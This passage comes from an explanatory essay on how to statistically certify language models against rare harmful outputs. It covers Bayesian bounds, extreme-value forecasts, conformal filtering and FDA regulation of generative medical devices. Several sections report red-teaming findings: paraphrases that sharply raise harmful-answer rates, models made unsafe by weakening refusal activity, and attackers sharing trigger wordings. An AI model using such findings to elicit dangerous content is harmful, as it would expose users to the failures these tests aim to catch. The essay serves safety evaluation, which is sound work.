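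Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much one can predict from a test without failures. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. Counted in outputs instead of hours, their result is that after n clean outputs, the probability that the next m are also clean is

P = n / (n + m).

When m equals n, this probability is 50%. After 3 million outputs without a failure, there is therefore an even chance that the next 3 million will also have none. The service in the example would produce that many in two and a half minutes. Its chance of getting through a week without a failure would be about 1 in 4,000.

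Running time is less of an obstacle for a language model than for flight software, because a developer can generate millions of answers in parallel. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. But they added that somebody also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and doubts about the test oracle, the means of telling right outputs from wrong ones, had become more important.

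For free text, the main limit is the oracle, the method used to decide whether an output is a failure. If people read only the outputs that a judge flags, the bound on the failure rate depends on how many failures the judge misses.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Developers know something about a system before the final test. They may have run earlier versions for years or reviewed the design. *Bayesian* statistics can include such knowledge. The assessor states a *prior*, a distribution that describes how probable each failure rate seemed before the test, and then updates it with the test results. The updated distribution also gives the probability that a system that passed has a failure rate below the limit, which an ordinary acceptance test does not provide.

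When the limit is very strict, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give an example in which the assessor wants an even chance that software will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must already be almost that confident before the test begins. A good track record provides only limited support for such confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, an assessor who started from ignorance would estimate its chance of succeeding in the next as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes out of ten.

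Assessors also rarely have grounds for a complete prior, and the shape of a convenient curve adds assumptions that nobody has justified. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, they instead state only the beliefs they can defend, then use the least favourable prior that agrees with those beliefs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

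Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, which is stricter than the limit L, and has no further beliefs. In the worst case, a system that meets ε fails at exactly that rate, and any other system fails at a rate just above L, where the test is least likely to expose it. After n outputs without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the limit is therefore at least

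θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

The table applies this to a limit of one in a million, with ε set at one in 10 million.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean outputs needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in a million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs slightly more outputs than the rule of three requires, although the two kinds of 95% confidence mean different things. Starting with 90% confidence cuts the testing by nearly three-quarters, but the assessor then has to justify that confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than the one the test is meant to establish.

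Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, such confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that stops the car. Such a system may be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, and past experience shows how often systems verified that way turned out to be sound. They note that nobody can prove the machine-learning parts of a car correct. In a chatbot that answers patients, the machine-learning part writes the answers, so this source of confidence is mostly missing. Caution is sensible even where engineers have detailed analyses. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses supporting claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

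The number of tests required can depend heavily on the shape of the prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many failure-free runs would give about 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will also succeed. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 runs are needed. They then kept only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst case within each range. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 runs, depending on the boundaries of the ranges. Most of the apparent evidence in the first calculation had therefore come from the prior's smooth shape.

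If the assessor has stated only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, one failure during the test reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. This is because, in the worst case, every system that meets ε is perfect, and a failure rules out a perfect system. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a lower bound on the failure rate. They can defend one for cars, since a tyre may burst however good the software is. An assessor of a language model would need a comparable argument that its rate of harmful answers cannot be below some figure.

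The basic method also assumes that the test cases are independent and that the system stays the same. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to include doubts about independence in the calculation. Including them can weaken the conclusion, because small departures from independence can change the result considerably, as Salako and Muhammad note. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to systems that change, but the assessor must then state a belief about how the old and new failure rates are related. A developer with a billion harmless conversations from the previous model would have to justify such a belief before counting any of them as evidence about the new one.

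Conservative Bayesian inference is still better than an informal claim that a system is "probably safe", because anyone can see which beliefs the conclusion depends on and redo the calculation with different ones. For a language model with a failure rate limit of one in a million, the calculation mostly shows how strong those beliefs would have to be to support the conclusion.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

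The methods so far use only the number of failures. Testers can also learn from near misses if they measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. An ordinary test with one output per prompt can hardly distinguish a prompt that fails once in 100,000 tries from one that never fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, measure each prompt's probability of failure and use it to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of that size.

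They start with each prompt's own failure probability q, which they call its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger usually lies in the few prompts with the highest values, and a larger deployment will include worse prompts than a small test does. The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts and measure q for each.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q.
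3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in n would reach, for a deployment of n prompts.

If the line is log(1/n) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a, then reversing the conversion gives

−log qₙ = C · n^(−c),

where qₙ is the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches, c = −1/a, and C is a constant.

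The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*. Just as averages of many independent values tend towards a bell curve, the largest of many values tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three other curves. For one of these, the *Gumbel* distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee that Gumbel is the right curve, or that a sample of 1,000 prompts is large enough for the line to be straight.

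This invented example extrapolates from two points instead of ten. Suppose that one prompt in 100 reaches a failure probability of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and one in 1,000 reaches one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 12 to 9, and under the formula it shrinks by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Number of prompts | Failure probability of the worst prompt, roughly |
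|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6,300 |

An ordinary test of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly record no failures, so it would not indicate the result in the last row. The forecast is also sensitive to the sample. If the value measured at 1,000 prompts had been a third as large, the forecast for a million would have been about one-seventh as large.

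To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them. In most experiments, q was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because this can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without any sampling. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast q for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000, so the largest forecasts covered 900 times as many prompts as the sample.

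The table shows the average factor by which the forecasts were off. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| Forecast quantity | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of prompts above a high failure probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one failure in the deployment | 20 times | 330 times |

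For the worst prompt, 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, so a minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average error. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve forecasts. Forecasting from the extremes is clearly better than extrapolating from typical prompts.

A fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. They then forecast whether the worst prompt would elicit the term more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. This is closer to what an acceptance test needs, but the sampling takes a lot of compute.

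### Measuring very small probabilities

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make this measurement cheaper. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. They therefore make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the part of its internal activity linked to refusal, sample answers from that version, and correct for the difference. The technique is called *importance sampling*, and its estimate from k answers is

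q ≈ (1/k) · Σ s(yᵢ) · P(yᵢ)/U(yᵢ),

where s is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the original model would give answer yᵢ, and U is the probability that the unsafe version would. If half of 500 answers are harmful, and each harmful one is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, the estimate is 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues tested this method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. It gave similar estimates to ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They compared it with ordinary samples of 10,000 answers per request, which cannot confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are as low as one in 200 billion, and these remain unchecked. The formula is correct on average for any unsafe version that can produce all the same answers as the original. But if the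 original model sometimes fails in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, a sample of 500 will usually miss this failure and the estimate will be too low.

Their ordinary samples also show that testing one answer per request can miss failures. Llama-3.1-8B, now an old model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when tested on its single most likely answer. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. However, a language model judged the answers, and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to flag at least one answer to 63% of requests whose answers were all safe. The 74% may therefore be much too high.

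Rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, 7,725 in all, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. The general pattern held in fresh samples of 100 answers per request. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a set of 100 original requests, and to 61% when each was replaced by its worst paraphrase.

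They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of the measured prompts with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Angell and colleagues call the resulting approximation reliable. They show the match in a graph but give no figure for the error.

This test was easy because Angell and colleagues divided the paraphrases at random, so nearly every "unseen" prompt was a rewording of a request already in the measured set. Dividing the original requests instead would have shown whether the method works for new ones. The prediction also covered only a little over twice as many prompts as the measured set. It cannot go much further, because the formula gives a probability of zero for anything worse than the worst prompt already measured. Angell and colleagues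 suggest feeding their estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues, which does extrapolate. Combining the two would be sensible, but only for people with access to the model's internal workings.

### Could a forecast clear a system for use?

If a developer accepted every system whose forecast risk was below the limit, a system exactly at the limit would pass about one time in three, rather than one in twenty, because Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts come without uncertainty estimates, so the developer can't use the upper end of an interval instead. The developer could measure forecast errors for many earlier models and choose a safety factor large enough to cover 95% of the underestimates. But given the errors found so far, this factor would be large, and it would hold only if the forecast errors for the new model resembled those for the earlier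 ones.

A deeper problem is that the evaluation set may not include the prompts that cause serious failures. The straight line describes prompts that become gradually worse. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 triggers an unrelated fault and fails every time. A sample of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including such a prompt. The ten highest scores would usually show no sign of the fault, however precisely the testers measured them, so the forecast would miss it.

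Butler and Finelli warned about this kind of extrapolation. Engineers sometimes run several separately written programs together so that one can cover for another's mistakes. If three such programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about once in 3 billion hours. But if the programs share a weakness that makes two of them fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The engineers would believe the system was over 300 times more reliable than it was.

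Jones and colleagues are more optimistic about going beyond the range they tested, writing that forecasting for billions of prompts "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". The extrapolation looks small on a log scale, but a service that receives 12 billion messages a week handles about 130,000 times as many prompts in that week as their largest test of the worst-prompt forecast. Their results are good evidence that the line often holds for up to 90,000 prompts of one kind, but there is no comparable evidence for billions of prompts from real users.

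The forecasts are more useful for rejecting a system than for accepting one. If 1,000 prompts produce no failures but the forecast is for many in the first week of use, the developer has good reason to delay release and examine the worst prompts, even if the forecast might be wrong by a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also propose monitoring the highest failure probability after release, when developers can use real prompts to correct the forecast. This would reduce guesswork about what users will ask, but the evidence would come from people already exposed to the risk.

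None of these methods gives a failure rate for people who are trying to make the system fail. Such users reword a request until something works instead of drawing prompts at random, so the worst paraphrase matters more to them than the average one. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt to the model's replies. Testers can search for bad prompts too, but Jones and colleagues point out that they can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

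Attackers can also share what they find, which can raise the failure rate even if the model doesn't change. Suppose one message in a billion happens to contain wording that always produces dangerous instructions. A service with 12 billion messages a week would have about 12 such failures a week. If someone published the wording and one message in a million came to use it, there would be about 12,000 a week, even if every earlier measurement of the failure rate had been correct.

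## Can a system be built so that a guarantee becomes possible?

A developer can change a system to suit the test, either by restricting it to a fixed list of outputs, as in a classifier, or by letting it withhold output that is likely to be wrong. The second option keeps the output open-ended and gives the developer some control over how many errors get through. Both changes make the system less useful, and a test that counts only errors doesn't measure that loss.

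### A fixed algorithm behind the conversation

In December 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A doctor first enters a treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients then report their readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation and a locked algorithm sets the dose.

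The app has only a few main outputs: a new dose, or an instruction to eat something sweet, check blood sugar, contact the doctor or seek medical attention. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention. Unless the doctor chooses otherwise, one adjustment can change a dose by at most 20%, so a misheard reading could raise a dose of 30 units only to 36. But four mistaken increases of 20% would roughly double a dose, if the doctor's maximum allowed it.

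The FDA's published summary lists software, cybersecurity and human factors testing, and states that "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* marks both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable". Neither document mentions a language model, gives an error rate for the conversation or reports a test of generated text. The human factors study comes closest to such a test, since its participants probably talked to the app. But it was meant to test whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, and the summary gives no counts.

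The company stated in a June 2026 press release that the product uses patient-facing language models (UpDoc (2026)). Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cautions that the release might concern a later version, while McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* links the release to the December clearance. The trade publication HLTH (2026) reports that a Stanford insulin trial supported the clearance, but the FDA's summaries don't mention one. According to Innolitics, the Stanford trial ended in December 2022, more than a year before the company publicly launched a product that reportedly used language models. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the text the current app generates.

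The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older program that also calculates insulin doses. This comparison suits the dosing algorithm, because engineers can check its results against the doctor's plan. It is much less informative about the conversation, which d-Nav lacks. Innolitics sees the main remaining risk as the language model extracting the wrong facts. If a patient says that her blood sugar is 118 and the app records 180, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 180, even if it works correctly.

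The narrow design does make this risk easy to test. A recorded reading is either right or wrong, so 299 randomly chosen spoken reports without an error would show that fewer than 1% are recorded wrongly. Testers could also check that the dose the app tells the patient matches the dose the algorithm calculated. The company may have run such tests, but the FDA's summaries give no results from them. The summaries do require future versions to pass 100% of automated tests and to keep "deterministic insulin dosing logic". Automated tests suit the algorithm better than the conversation, because a language model that passes them may still misunderstand a patient who words things differently.

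### Setting a threshold from labelled examples

UpDoc can lock at the right moment because the doctor's plan lists the symptoms it covers. A clinic's assistant that answers any question has no such list, so it needs another signal for when not to answer. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses labelled examples to set a threshold on such a signal. When a classifier is unsure, the method returns several labels instead of one, and the set contains the correct label with a probability chosen in advance.

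Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to other kinds of error. They describe the harm from each output by a number called the *loss*. Suppose the clinic's assistant answers only when its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a doctor. The loss is 1 if the patient receives an unacceptable answer and 0 if the answer is acceptable or the assistant withholds it. The clinic would set the threshold in five steps:

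1. Draw n questions at random from the deployment population and have the assistant answer them.
2. Give each answer a confidence score.
3. Have doctors mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable.
4. For each possible threshold, calculate the observed loss, which is the share of the n questions that would still get an unacceptable answer.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which this holds:

(n/(n + 1)) · (observed loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

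With 499 questions and a limit of 10%, the observed loss may be at most 9.8%, or 49 unacceptable answers.

The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the next patient's question gets an unacceptable answer. Even then, the average loss over all n + 1 questions stays within the limit. If the next question comes from the same population, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is within the limit too. The proof also requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss. The guarantee holds even if the model or the confidence score is poor, though a poor score will make the assistant withhold more answers.

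The rule keeps the average error within the chosen limit where the right answers are known. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to set how cautiously a program should outline gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp area it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average.

For an acceptance test, this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the 10% is also an average over all the sets of examples the clinic might have drawn. About 48% of the possible sets of 499 would lead to a true rate of unacceptable answers above 10%, assuming that no two scores are equal. To reduce that risk to 5%, the binomial test would allow 38 unacceptable answers instead of 49. Some conformal methods include this kind of safety margin. The clinic could also set the threshold by the simple rule, treat it as part of the system, and run an ordinary acceptance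 test on new questions.

The method also doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to rule out rare failures. With a limit of 0.1%, it needs at least 999 examples, and no unacceptable answer among them may get past the threshold. For 95% confidence, the clinic needs about 3,000 examples, by the rule of three.

### Choosing among answers and removing claims

Conformal prediction for a classifier checks every possible label, which is impossible for free text. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead sample answers one at a time. Their method discards answers that look poor or nearly repeat an earlier one, and stops when the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer. They use the binomial test on each combination of thresholds and correct for multiple tests, because any combination that passes can be used. If none passes, the method returns nothing.

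"Conformal Language Modeling" describes a method that returns a set of answers instead of one. In tests on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average error stayed within the chosen limit for each task. A radiologist might find a set of draft reports useful because she can recognise the right one, but a patient usually can't, and the other answers in the set may be dangerous.

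In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) describe a system that returns a single answer with the doubtful claims removed. They had GPT-4, now an old model, write an answer and split it into separate claims. It then wrote five more answers to the same question, and they scored each claim by how many of these also contained it. For each labelled example, they found the lowest threshold at which every remaining claim was true, then chose a single threshold high enough for the required share of examples. In use, the system drops all claims that score below this threshold and joins the rest into a new text.

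The evaluation used 50 hand-labelled answers for each of three tasks. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93% but removed about a quarter of the claims. These are large improvements, although some filtered biographies contained little more than a person's dates and occupation.

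The guarantee covers false claims but not omissions. In the earlier example of a patient with black stools, a filter might remove the bad advice to book an appointment in the next few weeks. Every remaining sentence would be true, but a filter can't add anything, so the answer still wouldn't tell her to get care the same day and would fail the doctors' most important criterion.

Claims can also depend on one another. Suppose an answer includes the claim that a patient can take paracetamol, followed by a warning against it for people with liver disease. If the warning has a low score, the filter may remove it and leave advice that is dangerous for some patients. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that checking claims separately is adequate for biographies but fails for reasoning, where each step depends on the steps before it. Methods that keep related claims together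 need a reliable map of which claims depend on which.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that a language model may add new false claims when it rewrites the filtered answer as readable text. It proposes calibrating how the model generates text instead of filtering the text afterwards. A clinic that uses a filter should have its doctors grade the text patients will read, because a guarantee about the list of claims may not hold for the rewritten version.

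### How much must the system withhold?

A system can meet a limit on errors by saying very little. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, sets the error to zero when no claims remain. Many other methods do the same. Suppose 60% of the clinic's filtered answers are empty and 10% contain a false claim. The clinic could truthfully report that 90% of its answers contain no false claims, but a quarter of its non-empty answers would contain one.

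It is more informative to limit the error rate among the answers given. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, works out how much a system must then withhold. If it fails at rate μ when it answers everything, and the limit is α, the share it withholds must be at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α).

In the best case, the system withholds only bad answers. If 24 of every 100 answers are bad and the limit is 10%, it has to withhold at least 15.6 of them, which leaves 8.4 bad answers among the 84.4 it gives. The table shows this minimum for five open models, all small by current standards, at the same limit.

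| Task | Average error when answering everything | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Putting information into fixed fields | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news articles | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions from a search engine | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Real systems have to withhold more answers than the minimum because their confidence scores can't perfectly separate good answers from bad ones. The best general score that Kotte tested, which compares several answers to the same question, had an AUROC of about 0.8 on the trivia and search questions and between 0.6 and 0.73 on the other tasks.

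Suppose the clinic's assistant fails 5% of the time and the clinic wants to reduce this to 1% of the answers the assistant gives. If the score separated good answers from bad ones perfectly, the assistant would withhold about 4% of its answers. With an AUROC of 0.8, and scores that follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad answers, it would have to withhold about 60%, leaving the doctors to answer most of the questions themselves.

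Kotte applied conformal methods with a safety margin to 716 combinations of model, task, score and limit (up to 20%). The most successful method could certify only 80 of them, or 11%, and certification was rare for tasks with many errors. None of these 80 exceeded its limit on the test data, and across five random splits only 1 of 409 certified combinations did. On average, the certified systems withheld 11.5% of their outputs. All of the tasks had answer keys, so these results don't show how well the methods would work when people disagree about what is acceptable.

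Filtering can remove an even larger share of the claims in medical answers. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) filtered answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, so that 90% would contain no false claims. The filter kept only 24% of the claims when it used Mohri and Hashimoto's score, and 39% when it used a score trained to keep as many claims as possible.

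Cherian and colleagues also tried lowering the guaranteed probability for each answer until the system could keep about 70% of the claims, which produced guarantees ranging from 50% to 85%. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The stated probabilities closely matched the results, but a clinic would be unlikely to send a patient an answer with a 37% chance of containing a false claim.

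Later work has not removed this trade-off. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models reference texts containing the needed information, but still found that filtering for high factuality often left empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many still contain enough correct information to answer the question. A clinic would therefore need to set a minimum for usefulness, along with the limit on errors, before the test.

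### An average over all patients

An average guarantee, like an overall failure rate, can hide frequent errors in a small group of questions, such as those about emergencies. For example, when Cherian and colleagues used a single threshold for all biographies, the error rate varied with how many people had read the subject's Wikipedia page.

A guarantee for each individual question would solve this, but mathematicians have shown that it requires either strong assumptions about the data or answers too vague to be useful. A new question may differ from every labelled example in a way that matters.

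Cherian and colleagues instead guarantee the error rate within groups that the developer chooses in advance, such as medical topics. On the biographies, their method kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, and the error rate was close to its target in every group. A clinic could get the same guarantee for emergencies by making them one of the groups. But the guarantee wouldn't cover a smaller group within that one, such as children with emergencies, unless the clinic added it too.

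Each added group needs its own labelled examples. If the clinic sets a separate threshold for each of 20 topics, with a limit of 1%, it needs at least 99 examples per topic, or 1,980 in all. With only 99, each topic's threshold must reject every bad answer among that topic's examples. For 95% confidence in each topic separately, the clinic needs about 6,000 examples in total.

The need for so many labels encourages developers to use language models as graders. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 150 answers themselves because they had found many errors in labels from paid crowd workers. Cherian and colleagues needed labels for thousands of answers, so they had GPT-3.5-Turbo check the medical claims against reference answers, many of which a language model had also written. The guarantee then means only that GPT-3.5-Turbo would find no unsupported claims. Correcting for its grading errors also requires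 human labels.

### When the examples no longer match

The threshold is reliable only while new questions and answers resemble the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims that GPT-4 had written, then applied them to answers from smaller models. The share of answers without false claims fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

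Kotte found the same weakness when moving thresholds from one data set to another, for example from trivia to search-engine questions. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 trials. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the threshold after each result, didn't reduce that number. But when the data changed gradually, it exceeded the limit in only 1 of 25 trials, compared with 15 of 25 for a fixed threshold. A clinic could reasonably use it to follow a slow change in patients' questions, but not to move its assistant to a new speciality.

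A stricter method releases an answer only when the evidence so far shows that the error rate is within the limit. Its error rate stayed within the limit in all 16 trials, and on easier data it still released 65% to 97% of outputs. But it needs feedback on whether every output was right, including those it withheld. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it releases, no method can guarantee the limit under every possible change unless it releases nothing.

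Such feedback would require the clinic's doctors to grade every answer, which would remove most of the reason for using the assistant. It is more practical to set the threshold again with new examples whenever the clinic changes the assistant or its uses. Replacing the model behind the assistant requires this even if patients keep asking the same questions, because the new model may make different mistakes with the same confidence.

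## What do regulators and developers accept as enough evidence?

So far the clinic has chosen its own acceptance criterion. A company selling the same assistant as a medical device in the United States would also have to satisfy the FDA, which has not decided what evidence it wants for generated text. In August 2026 the agency published its early thinking in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public.

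The FDA's discussion paper is not draft or final guidance. The FDA states that it does not propose policy changes or tell companies what evidence to submit, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm notes that key guidance came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. In the meantime, companies had to infer policy from the devices the agency authorized. For generated text, they have almost no such precedents. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. UpDoc's maker says its insulin app uses language models, but the FDA's public summaries of the app describe no test of generated text.

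### Examining a device like a doctor

The FDA writes that methods developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices (quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals). Those methods test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, and the agency thinks the range may now be too large for that to be practical. The agency is only partly right, because a wider range of inputs doesn't require a larger random sample. The harder problems are drawing the sample from real use and deciding which outputs are acceptable.

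The FDA is considering an alternative, a "competency-based" evaluation loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The agency reasons that nobody can test an open-ended device on every situation it might meet, just as nobody tests a doctor that way. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), companies would first run benchmarks without patients and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. They would have to test the finished device, with its instructions, search tools and filters, and not just the language model inside it. Innolitics lobbied for some of these ideas and sells related services, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm, but the law firms' summaries agree with its account of the proposal.

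The amount of evidence needed would depend on a grid with two axes, how independently the device acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A device may only inform, direct someone's action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. On the harm axis, advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive. Devices for patients may rank higher than devices for doctors, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

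The clinic's assistant would rank high, since its answer to the woman with black stools directs what she does next, and a wrong answer could kill her. But the clinic could not get a maximum failure rate from the grid. Covington points out that the FDA does not state how much scrutiny each region of the grid calls for, or how the regions correspond to the three legal risk classes of medical devices.

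For the benchmarks, the FDA proposes ten elements:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Sends patients to care neither too late nor too readily |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resists manipulation without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Expressing uncertainty | Avoids false confidence and defers to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
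| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and does not settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain and empathetic language, no coercion |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Holds up over repeated runs, paraphrases and long conversations |
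| Generalisability | Subgroups | Works across demographic groups, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Agents | Safe action | Notices tool errors and stops for a human before irreversible steps |

Companies would choose elements to suit the device's use and risk, and the last element would apply only to devices that plan and act in several steps. The list is a sensible guide to what can go wrong, but high scores on all ten elements would not show how often a device fails in use.

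The proposed rules for each test are close to those of the IDx-DR trial. Companies would fix their methods and acceptance criteria in advance, base rubrics on clinical guidelines or have experts validate them, and use graders independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM", and Innolitics takes this to mean that the FDA would accept a language-model judge.

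Presumably, then, a device built on one company's model could not use another of that company's models as its judge. This would remove a conflict of interest and probably reduce self-preference. But it would not make the judge's mistakes independent of the device's, so doctors would still need to label a sample of the device's outputs.

Benchmarks can't show how patients and doctors will actually use a device, so the FDA is also considering five kinds of clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists them in rising order of rigour:

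1. Retrospective evaluation: the device processes stored inputs from real patients.
2. Shadow deployment: the device runs alongside live care, and staff record its outputs without using them.
3. Standardised patient interactions: trained actors play patients.
4. Clinician adjudication: doctors grade its outputs on real cases.
5. Prospective studies: patients or doctors use the device under a study plan, sometimes with random assignment.

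That order differs from the order of usefulness for estimating a failure rate. Shadow deployment can supply a random sample of real requests without exposing anyone to the answers, but patients cannot continue a conversation when they never see the assistant's replies. Actors can hold a whole conversation, but testers write their parts, so the mix of questions may differ from what patients ask. A prospective study can have real patients and full conversations, but it exposes people to an uncleared device. The FDA suggests that it might not require a prospective study for every device.

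### As good as which doctor?

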